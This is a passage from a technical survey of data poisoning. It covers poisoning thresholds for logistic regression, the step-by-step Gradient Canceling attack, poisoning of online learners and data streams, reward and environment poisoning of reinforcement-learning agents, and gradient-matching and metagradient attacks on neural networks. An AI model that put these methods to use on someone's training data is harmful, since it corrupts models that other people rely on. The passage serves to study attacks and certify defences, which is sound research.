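Take the inner product with θ*. Each added example then contributes mⱼ/(1 + e^(mⱼ)), which is at most 0.2785, so

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{G^{\top}\theta^{*}+\lambda\|\theta^{*}\|^{2}}{0.2785}$$

When there is no clean data, G is zero and the right side equals Liu and Zhu's teaching dimension before rounding up. When λ = 0, dividing both sides by N gives the threshold τ.

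If inputs are unrestricted and the right side is positive, the minimum number of added examples is exactly the right side rounded up. The construction above still works with G + λθ* in place of ḡ. If the right side is zero or negative, one added example is enough.

With λ = 0.1, an attacker could teach the earlier target θ* = (3, 4) with nine examples if there were no other training data. Suppose the training set already contains 100 clean examples, each with a margin of −2 under this target. Each adds 2/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 1.76 to the numerator, for a total of 176, while the penalty adds only 2.5. The attacker then needs 642 examples, almost all of them to offset the clean data.

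### The same mistakes for fewer examples

Dividing that target by 20 gives (0.15, 0.2), which classifies every input as (3, 4) does. But the clean margins are only −0.1, and the attacker needs 19 examples instead of 642. Without a penalty, the thresholds as ratios are about 6.3 for (3, 4) and 0.19 for (0.15, 0.2).

A one-feature version shows where the poisoned examples have to go. Suppose there are 1,000 clean examples, all at x = 1 and labelled positive, and the learner has no penalty or bias term. Any negative weight misclassifies all of them. The poisoned examples are also labelled positive, but have negative x.

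| Target weight | Margin of each clean example | Examples needed, any input | Position of those examples | Examples needed, inputs between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 6,327 | about −0.64 | 6,327 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 189 | about −12.8 | 1,106 |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | 19 | about −128 | 1,011 |

With no limit on inputs, one example can be enough. A single point at x = −2,000 makes the learner return a weight of about −0.00055, and with that weight it still gets all 1,000 clean examples wrong.

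The threshold therefore keeps an attacker from producing certain exact parameters, but it doesn't protect the model's accuracy. An attacker who only wants wrong predictions can choose a less confident target with the same decision boundary. A teacher who needs only the boundary can do the same.

Limits on input values provide much of the protection here. If every input must lie between −1 and 1, the best poisoned example for the two smaller targets is at −1, where it has the same effect as a clean example with its label flipped. The attacker needs more than one of these for every clean example, however close to zero the target weight is. For the weight −0.1, this limit raises the threshold from 0.19 to about 1.1 poisoned examples per clean example. It makes no difference for −2, because the best position was already within the limit.

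A target with a high threshold may still be harmless. Lu, Kamath and Yu give an example with three points on a line, positive at −1 and 1 and negative at 0. Logistic regression with a bias term assigns every point a 2/3 probability of being positive. Doubling the model's parameters raises that probability to 4/5 and changes no predictions. Yet the doubled model has a threshold of about 0.67, which means an attacker must add two positive examples to the original three points to reach it.

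The same method works on real data. On the full MNIST set of handwritten digits, halving the parameters of a harmful logistic regression target lowered the threshold estimate from 1.15 to 0.54. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, the loss of accuracy rose from 22.97 to 44.11 percentage points.

### Gradient Canceling

The attack in these experiments is Gradient Canceling, a refinement of the KKT attack. It works for any differentiable model, including neural networks, and needs no retraining while it searches for poisoned points:

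1. Choose a target model that performs badly.
2. Compute ḡ, the average clean gradient at the target.
3. Start with a random sample of clean examples as the poison, keeping their labels.
4. Compute the poison's average gradient ḡₚ and move the poisoned inputs to reduce ½‖ḡ + εḡₚ‖².
5. If there are limits on the inputs, move any that break them back to the nearest permitted value. Repeat from step 4.

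Lu, Kamath and Yu created targets with an existing method that changes a trained model's parameters directly, in whichever direction does the most damage. Bigger changes do more damage but usually raise the threshold. They recommend preparing several targets, discarding those whose thresholds exceed the available ratio, and running the attack with the rest. In their main tests, however, they used one target per model at every ratio, including ratios far below its threshold.

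These tests involved ten or more classes, so the two-class constant of 0.2785 is too small. A poisoned example can support the target's parameters more strongly when several wrong classes compete with its label. For c classes the constant is 𝒲((c − 1)/e), where 𝒲 is the Lambert function, defined by 𝒲(a)e^𝒲(a) = a. The constant is about 1.10 for ten classes and 3.15 for 200, so the proved thresholds are roughly 1/4 and 1/11 of those the two-class formula gives.

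Lu, Kamath and Yu report the two-class values anyway, because they found that these values better predict when the attack succeeds. The values are estimates, and an attack can succeed below them. For example, an earlier attack produced a logistic regression model on MNIST at a ratio of 1, although the two-class formula gives that model a threshold of 2.33. The ten-class formula gives about 0.59, which is consistent with the attack's success.

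The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed after retraining from scratch. The earlier attack, TGDA (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022), estimates how the trained model will respond to each change in the poison. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet contain small colour photographs in 10 and 200 classes, respectively. ResNets are a standard type of image-recognition network.

| Data and model | Accuracy before | Loss if the target replaces the model | Two-class threshold | Proved threshold | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 10% | Gradient Canceling, at two-class threshold | TGDA, 3% |
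|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 70.87 | 1.15 | 0.29 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 69.66 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 20.03 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 19.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 24.78 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.77 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 19.98 | 5.54 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65 | 24.77 | 1.08 | 0.10 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 22.79 | 4.42 |

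At 3%, Gradient Canceling did at least twice as much damage as TGDA on every model, and about eight times as much on logistic regression. At the two-class threshold, it did nearly as much damage as replacing the model with the target.

### Why is there so much damage below the threshold?

A ratio of 3% is far below even the proved thresholds, so the learner cannot have reached any of these targets. It can still learn another model that is almost as bad. On MNIST, 10% poison was enough to reduce logistic regression's accuracy by 90% as much as reaching the target would have.

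In the one-feature example, the target −2 has a threshold of 6.3 poisoned examples per clean example, and the best ones for it are at about −0.64. If the attacker adds only two of these per clean example, the learner returns a weight of about −0.31, which is far from −2 but still gets every clean example wrong.

Missing the target can even help the attacker. With the halved MNIST target and a ratio of 1, logistic regression lost 79.55 points of accuracy, although reaching the target would have lowered accuracy by only 70.87 points.

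The threshold is therefore most useful to an attacker who needs particular parameters, or to a defender who wants to rule them out. To guarantee that poisoning cannot reduce accuracy below some level, a defender would have to show that the attacker cannot reach any model below that level, including the low-confidence ones.

### How much do input limits protect in practice?

The attacks in the table had no limit on pixel values. When Lu, Kamath and Yu clipped the poisoned images to the range of the clean data, the damage to logistic regression fell from about 23 points to 11 at 3% poisoning, and from 64 to 27 at 10%. The attack also lost a good part of its effect on the two MNIST networks.

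The difference is much larger when the victim trains only a linear classifier on top of a fixed network that turns images into features. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 with 3% poison in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. Without limits on the poisoned inputs, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 29.54 points, using inputs about 100 times larger than the clean ones. When they clipped the poisoned images and added a penalty for differing from the originals, accuracy fell by only 2.50 points. For a network trained on a different set of images, the same limits reduced the drop in accuracy from 39.35 points to 4.40.

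Part of this protection comes from the difficulty of the search rather than from the limits themselves. The same researchers got better results by first choosing harmful features and then searching for images that produce them. With the weakest penalty they tried, this method removed 14.37 points in the first setting and 33.45 in the second. However, about a tenth of the poisoned images in the second setting had abnormally large values.

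*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) tested two attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Both could alter 2.5% of the training images and had to keep every pixel valid. Gradient Canceling reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than one point, and the paper attributes the difference from the 2023 results to the pixel limit. But a newer attack, which computes gradients through the whole training process, reduced accuracy by 14 points under the same limit.

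The victim was a smaller network than the ResNet-18 in the table, and the attackers replaced images instead of adding them. Replacing images probably matters little, since on MNIST it only raised Gradient Canceling's damage from 22.97 to 23.10 points. The pixel limit evidently stops Gradient Canceling from working well, but it doesn't make the classifier safe.

### Why is the condition weaker for neural networks?

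The thresholds for neural networks come from the last layer alone. A network turns an input into features and applies a linear model to them, so the argument about inner products still holds for that layer. If the ratio is below the proved threshold, the poison cannot cancel the last layer's gradient, and the target is out of reach.

Being above the threshold guarantees much less than it does for two-class logistic regression. The same poisoned examples also have to cancel the gradients of all the earlier layers, and attackers can no longer place examples wherever they like in feature space, because some points there may not correspond to any input.

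Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, point out that a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than a typical network has parameters. The gradients that images can produce are therefore a small part of all possible gradients, and a smaller part still if the images have to look legitimate. Using many images helps, but not always enough. An attacker who controls 1,500 images, 3% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, can adjust about 4.6 million values, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. To cancel the clean data's gradient exactly at the target model, the attacker would have to satisfy 11 million equations with 4.6 million unknowns, which is impossible for most targets.

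The three-layer MNIST network may be an example of this gap. At a ratio of 1, well above its proved threshold of 0.63, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by only 12.05 points, while the target model would have lowered it by 20.03. The experiment doesn't show whether the target was unreachable or the search failed to find the right images.

Even perfect cancellation would not ensure that the learner ends up at the target. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so a stationary point need not be a minimum, and training may settle at a different stationary point. In an extreme case, a network has no bias terms and all its weights are zero. With standard activation functions such as ReLU, its gradient is zero on any dataset, so it counts as reachable without any poison. But training normally starts from random weights and almost never ends there.

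## What changes when the learner updates one example at a time?

Many systems update their current model after each new example and never refit it to the whole dataset. For these sequential learners, the order of the examples matters, and teaching becomes a control problem. The current model is the state, each example is an input that changes it, and the target model is the state the teacher wants to reach. The teacher looks for the shortest sequence of examples that produces the target model, instead of the smallest training set.

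### Seven examples to reach one half

Suppose a learner predicts y as wx and takes a gradient step of size 0.1 on the squared loss ½(wx − y)² after each example:

$$w\leftarrow w+0.1\,(y-wx)\,x$$

The learner starts at w = 0. Training on (1, 1) and then (1, 0) moves w to 0.1 and then to 0.09. In the opposite order, w stays at 0 and then rises to 0.1. Ordinary least squares fits both examples together, so it returns 0.5 in either order.

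Now suppose the target is 0.5, and inputs and labels must lie between −1 and 1. While w is at most 0.5, the example (1, 1) increases it the most, and t copies give w = 1 − 0.9ᵗ. That is 0.469 after six examples and 0.522 after seven, so the teacher needs seven. To hit the target exactly, the last label should be about 0.783 instead of 1. If labels have no limit, the single example (1, 5) is enough.

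Larger weights take more examples to reach because the steps get shorter as w grows. An example with label 1 moves w by 0.1(1 − wx)x. Once w is above 0.5, this step is largest at x = 1/(2w), where it equals 0.025/w. Raising w from 0.5 to 2 takes 75 examples, but lowering it back to 0.5 takes only seven, because the example (1, −1) produces a large error and so a large step.

### Choosing the best next example

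Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, proposed a greedy teacher, which always shows the example that brings the learner closest to the target. If g is the gradient of the loss on an example and η is the step size, the squared distance to the target changes by

$$\eta^2\|g\|^2-2\eta\,\langle w-w^{*},\,g\rangle$$

and the teacher picks the example that makes this as negative as possible. Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the example's difficulty and the inner product its usefulness. A difficult example causes a big step, which may overshoot or go sideways. Difficulty counts for more when the step size is large.

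They also prove when greedy teaching is exponentially fast, meaning that each example removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. Suppose the teacher can construct an input x = γ(w − w*), which lies along the line from the target to the current model. The gradient then lies along the same line, and one update gives

$$w_{\text{new}}-w^{*}=(1-\eta\gamma\ell')\,(w-w^{*})$$

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. If the teacher can always keep ηγℓ′ between some positive constant and 1, the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The squared, hinge and logistic losses all qualify. A teacher who must choose from a fixed pool of examples, but may rescale them, needs a pool that covers enough directions.

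Experiments on linear models also showed that order matters. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the examples the teacher had selected converged more slowly than training on them in the teacher's sequence.

The teacher may not need to choose the inputs. *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves that teaching can still be exponentially fast when the teacher draws inputs at random and constructs only the labels. With squared loss, the input sets the direction of the learner's step, and the teacher controls its length through the label. If the inputs point in uniformly random directions in d dimensions, the best label removes on average 1/d of the squared distance to the target, or 10% per example for ten features.

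### When is greedy teaching too slow?

Liu and colleagues guarantee that the greedy teacher is at least as fast as random examples under a condition called teaching monotonicity. This condition requires that a model closer to the target than another remains at least as close after each receives its best next example. It also implies the stronger result that greedy teaching is optimal, because by induction no other sequence can get ahead of the greedy one.

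They state that squared loss meets the condition when the inputs fill a ball. This is correct if labels are unrestricted, because one example can then move the learner to the target from any starting point. It fails when labels are bounded. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) shows this by finding much shorter sequences for a learner with two parameters, a step size of 0.01, and inputs and labels of length at most 1.

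| Start | Target | Optimal control | Straight line | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 148 | 161 | 233 |
| (4, 0) | (0, 2) | 221 | 330 | 721 |
| (8, 0) | (0, 4) | 292 | 867 | 2,667 |
| (16, 0) | (0, 8) | 346 | 2,849 | 10,581 |

(The paper prints the starts and targets the other way round, which cannot be right. One example can raise the squared length of the parameter vector by only about 0.005, so going from length 8 to length 16 would take more than 38,000 examples. With the endpoints swapped, a direct calculation gives almost exactly the printed straight-line counts.)

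As in the one-parameter case, the differences arise because moving outwards is slow. The straight line from (16, 0) to (0, 8) passes within 7.2 of the origin, and the stretch from there out to 8 takes more than 2,500 of its 2,849 steps. The greedy teacher does worse because it reduces the distance to the target quickly at first but ends up where it can move outwards only slowly. The optimal path has only 346 steps, too few to move outwards very far, so it has to stay at least about 7.9 from the origin and curve around it.

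To find such paths, Lessard and colleagues fix a number of steps, use a solver to check whether any sequence of that length reaches the target, and search for the smallest number that works. They also study the limit of very small steps with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in control theory that gives conditions every optimal path must satisfy. In that limit, some optimal path always stays within a two-dimensional plane, however many parameters the model has, which makes the search far easier. But the result is a fixed list of examples, and small numerical errors accumulate as the learner works through it, so in practice a teacher would have to watch the learner and adjust the remaining examples.

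### Poisoning a data stream

An attacker who poisons a data stream also has to decide when to alter examples. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018), the attacker knows the whole stream in advance and may alter at most K examples. In the semi-online version only the final model matters, while in the fully online version the attacker wants to do damage throughout the stream.

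Mei and Zhu's gradient does not apply here, because a model partway through a stream does not minimise any training objective and so has no KKT conditions. Wang and Chaudhuri instead apply the chain rule to the updates:

$$\nabla_{x_i}F=\nabla F(w_T)^{\top}\,J_{T-1}\,J_{T-2}\cdots J_{i+1}\,K_i$$

Here F is the attacker's objective, w_T is the final model and xᵢ is the input at position i. Kᵢ is the derivative of the next model with respect to xᵢ, and each J is the derivative of one model with respect to the previous one. In the one-parameter learner with x = 1, each J is 0.9, so twenty further updates erase about 88% of an example's effect. An attacker who cares about the final model therefore does better to change late examples. If the step size is instead 0.1/t at step t, changing early examples works better, because the first example gets a step 400 times as large as the 400th and later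 updates erase less than half of the first example's effect.

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks followed this pattern on streams of 400 examples. Attacks on the final model concentrated on the end of the stream when the step size was constant or fell slowly, and on the beginning when it fell fast. Learners with fast-falling step sizes were the most vulnerable. The best of these attacks did more damage than one that ignored the order of the stream, although none was very effective on a simple synthetic dataset. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture, but did not test, that averaging the models from the second half of the stream would help, because no single example would then matter much.

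Real attackers rarely know what data will arrive next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the attack as stochastic control. At each step the attacker sees the current model θₜ and the new example zₜ, and replaces zₜ with aₜ, so as to minimise

$$\mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big[\lambda\,g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t)+g_{\text{per}}(z_t,a_t)\big]$$

The first cost measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, the second measures how much the attacker has changed the example, and γ, which is below 1, discounts future costs. The attacker plans several steps ahead, using past examples as stand-ins for future ones, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

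In one test, the data came from two clusters centred at −1 and 1. The learner's estimates of the centres started at −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted to push them out to −3 and 3. Over 500 steps, the total cost was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 with a greedy attack, which made little progress because the cost of a large change was too high at each step. The planning attack made large changes early on to move the centres quickly, despite their high cost, then needed only small changes to hold them there. Its total cost was 1,265, almost as low as the 1,256 of an attacker who knew the whole stream.

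Zhang and colleagues also prove that not knowing the data distribution adds at most γCδ/(1 − γ)² to the attacker's total cost, where C is the largest possible cost per step and δ is the total absolute difference between the true and estimated distributions. At γ = 0.99, the value they used, no strategy can have a total cost above 100C, so the bound is informative only if δ is below about 0.01. The experiments are better evidence that the attacker needs no foresight. On real data, the planning attack matched the fully informed one in all seven cases where it could look 80 steps ahead.

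### Changing what an agent wants to do

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. At each step it takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the value Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by γ. The attacker wants the agent to learn a target policy π†.

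Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, study a victim that learns from a fixed log of experience. It estimates the transition probabilities P̂ and the average reward R̂ for each action in each state, then computes the best policy. The attacker changes the logged rewards from r⁰ to r:

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{r,\,Q}\ \ &\|r-r^0\|\\ \text{subject to}\ \ &Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q(s',\pi^{\dagger}(s'))\\ &Q(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\ge Q(s,a)+m\quad\text{for every }a\neq\pi^{\dagger}(s)\end{aligned}$$

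The margin m > 0 rules out ties. The equation for Q normally contains a maximum over the next action, but the attacker knows which action should have the highest value and can replace the maximum with that action's value. All the constraints are then linear, so the problem is convex and a solver finds the global optimum. Fixing the target removes the inner optimisation, as it does in the KKT attack. A solution always exists if the log contains every action in every state.

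Let G be the largest amount by which some other action beats the target action in the clean data, plus m. If T is the number of records and n is the smallest number for any pair of state and action, the least effort, measured as Euclidean distance, satisfies

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,G\sqrt{n}\ \le\ \|r-r^0\|\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,G\sqrt{T}$$

The lower bound holds because changing each average reward by at most c changes any value by at most c/(1 − γ), so it shrinks the gap between two values by at most 2c/(1 − γ).

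For example, suppose there are two states, and in both, staying earns 1 and moving to the other state earns 0. With γ = 0.9, staying has value 10 and moving has value 9. The log has four records, one for each action in each state, and the attacker wants the agent to always move, with a margin of 1. Then G = 2, and the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. The optimal attack swaps the two rewards in each state, which takes an effort of 2.

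The attacker may also be able to change which states actions lead to. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, study attacks on both rewards and transitions and conclude that an attacker can teach any target policy under mild conditions. Some conditions are necessary if the attacker can change only the transitions. In the two-state example, staying earns 1 per step wherever the agent ends up, so no change to the transitions can make moving the better choice.

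### Adapting to the learner

When the agent learns as it acts, the attacker can adjust the rewards to its progress. The victim in Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of values and after each step updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)$$

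The agent usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes explores at random. The attacker may change each reward by at most Δ and wants to minimise the expected number of steps at which the agent's policy differs from the target policy.

If Δ is below ½(1 − γ) times the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state, the agent eventually learns the correct policy regardless of the attack. If Δ is above ½(1 + γ) times the largest gap that the attacker must overcome, a fixed change to each action's reward is enough for the attack to succeed. For a chain of five states with γ = 0.9, these limits are 0.0069 and 0.132. The theory doesn't determine whether attacks can succeed between these limits, but some succeeded at Δ = 0.1 in the experiments.

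A fixed attack can succeed but be very slow, because the agent has to wander into distant states before it can learn anything there. An adaptive attacker first rewards the agent for walking to the most distant target state, teaches it the desired action there, and then moves on to the next. Zhang and colleagues prove that in some environments, such as grids, this takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of states if there are few target states and Δ is large enough, while their guarantee for the fixed attack is exponential.

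On the five-state chain, a fixed attack with Δ = 0.2 left the agent off target for an average of 9,430 of its first 100,000 steps. An adaptive attack with Δ = 1 reduced this to about 30. Part of this difference comes from the larger Δ. In another experiment, both kinds of attack had Δ = 2, and as the chain grew from 3 to 12 states, the number of off-target steps rose roughly exponentially under the best fixed attack found but linearly under the adaptive attacks. At Δ = 0.1, adapting gave no advantage.

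Larger agents based on neural networks are also vulnerable. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) made such agents learn poor policies by corrupting the rewards at a small fraction of training steps, without knowing the learning algorithm or the environment.

### The teaching dimension of Q-learning

The teaching dimension counts examples for a batch learner, but for Q-learning, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, define it as the expected number of steps the best teacher needs in the worst case. This number depends heavily on what the teacher controls. In the table, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode, and D the number of steps to the hardest state to reach. The agent explores with probability q, and p is the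 smallest nonzero transition probability.

| What the teacher controls | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|
| States, actions and rewards | S |
| States and rewards | S(A − 1) |
| Rewards, and which of the possible transitions occurs | at most of order SAH/(1 − q)ᴰ |
| Rewards only | at most of order SAH/((1 − q)p)ᴰ |

A teacher with full control shows the desired action once in each state with a large enough reward. If the agent chooses its own actions, the desired one may rank last. If the agent also never explores, the teacher then has to punish the other A − 1 actions one by one. With ten states and four actions, teaching takes 10 steps with full control and up to 30 with an agent that chooses its own actions and never explores.

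The exponential factors appear once the agent has to travel, because in the worst case a single exploratory action on the way to a distant state wastes the rest of the episode. For D = 10 and q = 0.1, exploration multiplies the number of steps by only about 2.9. If each correct action also works only half the time, the factor rises to about 2,900. Zhang and colleagues prove nearly matching lower bounds, so no choice of rewards avoids this growth for the hardest environments. Finding the shortest teaching sequence for a particular environment is NP-hard.

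These counts assume that one reward can move an action to the top or bottom of the agent's ranking. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, several visits may be necessary, and the paper leaves that case open.

### Which policies can rewards teach?

Ma and colleagues' guarantee that a batch attack always exists requires a log that covers every action and a learner that estimates each reward separately. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on coverage itself, for whole sequences of behaviour instead of single steps.

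When there are too many states to list, a learner can't keep a separate estimate for each one, so many learners share parameters across states. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives a tight characterisation of reward poisoning in linear environments, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of an action's features. In these environments, changing the reward for one action also changes the estimates for every action with overlapping features. If two actions have identical features, they have identical values, and no rewards can teach the agent to prefer one of them. Ma and colleagues found a similar limit when they attacked a standard controller for linear systems. The controller can only learn policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost, so there are some linear policies that an attacker cannot make it learn.

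## Can optimal attacks be computed for neural networks?

Researchers can compute strong attacks on neural networks, but they have published proofs of optimality only for much smaller models. The strongest attacks follow gradients, as Mei and Zhu's do, but neural networks violate the assumptions that made Mei and Zhu's gradients easy to compute.

### One training set, many models

Mei and Zhu's method requires each training set to determine a single model, the one that minimizes a convex objective. A neural network can usually fit the same data with many different sets of weights, and the set it learns depends on its random initialization and the order of the training examples.

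Any model with more parameters than data has this problem. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is (1, 1) with label 1. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. Gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5) if it starts at (0, 0), and at (0.7, 0.3) if it starts at (0.4, 0). The first model predicts 0.5 for the input (1, 0) and the second predicts 0.7, so an attacker who doesn't know the initial weights can't predict the result exactly. The implicit function theorem doesn't apply either, because every entry of the curvature matrix is 1, so the matrix has no inverse.

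Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two sources of error in predicting how a change in the data will affect a model. If f is the true outcome, which varies with the random choices in training, and f̂ is the prediction, then

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first term but not the second. An attacker can therefore try to maximize the average damage over random seeds, or assume a particular seed and optimize for that training run. The best data for these two goals may differ.

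A third difficulty is that training usually stops after a set number of steps, at a point that need not be a minimum. The KKT conditions don't describe such a model. Computing the exact derivative then requires applying the chain rule through every update, as in Wang and Chaudhuri's attack on data streams. Training a neural network may take thousands of updates, each changing millions or billions of parameters.

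### What do the approximations give up?

**Influence functions** use the implicit-function derivative anyway. They estimate how a small change δ to one training example z affects some measurement m of the trained model θ̂, such as its loss on a test image:

$$\Delta m\approx-\frac1n\,\nabla m(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\big[\nabla_z\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta$$

Here n is the number of training examples and H is the curvature matrix of the average training loss. To make H invertible, researchers add a small number, called damping, to its diagonal. In the two-weight example, with damping of 0.1, the formula predicts that raising the label by 1 raises each weight by 0.476, while the true figure is 0.5. Large networks need a further approximation because H is too big to compute.

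Koh and Liang brought influence functions to modern machine learning in 2017. According to *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), Koh and Liang flipped 77% of the test labels in a dog-versus-fish task by altering two training images for each test image. But they retrained only the last layer on fixed features, which is a convex problem. For whole networks, Ilyas and Engstrom tested the best earlier estimates by removing random 1% subsets of the training data. For a CIFAR-10 image classifier, the predicted losses had a correlation of only 0.25 with the true losses. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the predictions were no better than guessing.

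**Unrolling** differentiates through a few training steps instead of the whole run. In MetaPoison (2020), Huang, Geiping and colleagues averaged such gradients over several partly trained models, so that the poison would depend less on any one of them. They also poisoned classifiers trained by Google's AutoML service, whose training procedure they could not see.

The effect of changing a label after a few training steps can be a poor guide to its effect after full training. Suppose a learner with step size 0.1 fits one weight to an example with x = 1 and another, independent weight to an example with x = 0.1. After two steps, raising the first label by 1 has increased its weight by 0.19, while raising the second label by 1 has increased its weight by only 0.02. After full training, the increases are 1 and 10. An attacker who wants to raise the sum of the weights but looks only two steps ahead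 would change the wrong label.

**Feature collision** avoids the bilevel problem by treating the network's features as fixed. In *Poison Frogs* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues start with a base image b and look for a similar image x that has almost the same features as the target image t:

$$\min_x\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The function φ turns an image into features, and β sets how closely x must resemble b. A person would give x the label of b, but a classifier trained on x tends to give that label to t as well. One poisoned image was enough when the victim retrained only the last layer. When the victim trains the whole network, φ changes and can learn to separate x from t. In that case, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target.

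**Gradient matching** fixes the model instead. In *Witches' Brew* (2021), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues take a network trained on clean data, with parameters θ, and compute the gradient that would teach it the wrong label y′ for the target image. They then make small changes δᵢ to some training images so that their combined gradient points in the same direction:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\ell(t,y';\theta),\ \sum_i\nabla_\theta\ell(x_i+\delta_i,y_i;\theta)\Big)$$

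If the directions agree, a small training step on the poisoned images also moves the network towards the wrong label. This attack matches gradients at the model the victim would have had without poison, whereas Gradient Canceling balances them at the model the attacker wants. The match may not hold at the other models training passes through. Still, the attack was the first to cause chosen errors in networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset, which has over a million images.

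*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treats poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds. Its TGDA attack alternates between improving the poison and training the victim, with 20 victim steps for each attacker step. The attacker's step uses the implicit-function derivative, which is exact only at a minimum of the training loss, and 20 victim steps may not reach one. A separate network generates all the poisoned images together, so the attack takes no longer when it uses more of them.

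Lu and colleagues compared TGDA with earlier methods on full datasets, using 3% poison. An unrolling attack called back-gradient had worked well on 1,000 MNIST images. On the full MNIST set, it took 239 hours to lower a three-layer network's accuracy by 0.37 points, while TGDA took 15 hours to lower it by 1.50. On CIFAR-10, TGDA lowered a classifier's accuracy by 5.54 points and MetaPoison lowered it by 2.05, but MetaPoison was designed to change the label of a single image rather than to raise overall error.

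In 2021, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues compared targeted attacks and backdoors on a common benchmark. The attacks' success depended heavily on experimental details, such as the victim's architecture and whether it trained on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images. Dataset size also mattered in experiments by Lu and colleagues, where two earlier attacks on MNIST became weaker as the training set grew, even though the poisoning ratio stayed at 3%.

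### Differentiating through the whole of training

A computer can apply the chain rule to an entire training run, but the obvious method stores the result of every operation. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* says this would take terabytes even for MNIST. Its algorithm, REPLAY, saves only some intermediate states and recreates the others by repeating parts of the training. For T steps and a chosen number k, it stores on the order of k logₖT states and runs the training 1 + logₖT times. With 1,024 steps and k = 32, that is about 64 states and three runs. Each differentiated step also takes more computation than an ordinary one.

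The resulting gradient is exact but often useless, because in standard training a tiny change in the data can affect the final model erratically, and the computed gradients are often infinite. The researchers therefore made the victim's training smoother, for example by averaging neighbouring values instead of taking their maximum, and by dividing the last layer's output by ten.

This is the metagradient attack that lowered accuracy by 14 points on CIFAR-10. It worked without knowledge of the seed, since each test used new initial weights and a new data order. Its success depended partly on the smoother training. In an ordinary training run, the same poison lowered accuracy by only 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%.

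Ilyas and Engstrom use REPLAY to estimate the effect of removing data. With the seed fixed, their predictions had correlations with the true losses of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, in the same tests where the earlier methods did poorly. Each gradient covers only one measured behaviour, but *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many at once. The correlation tests removed a random 1% of the data, which is a mild change. An optimised attack may change the model so much that a linear estimate is no longer accurate.

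An exact gradient also doesn't guarantee an optimal attack, because gradient ascent can stop at a local optimum, as happened with just two points and a support vector machine.

### Writing the whole training run as one problem

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* instead searches for the global optimum. It represents the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test in a single mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can be any number in a range.

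The encoding has three parts:

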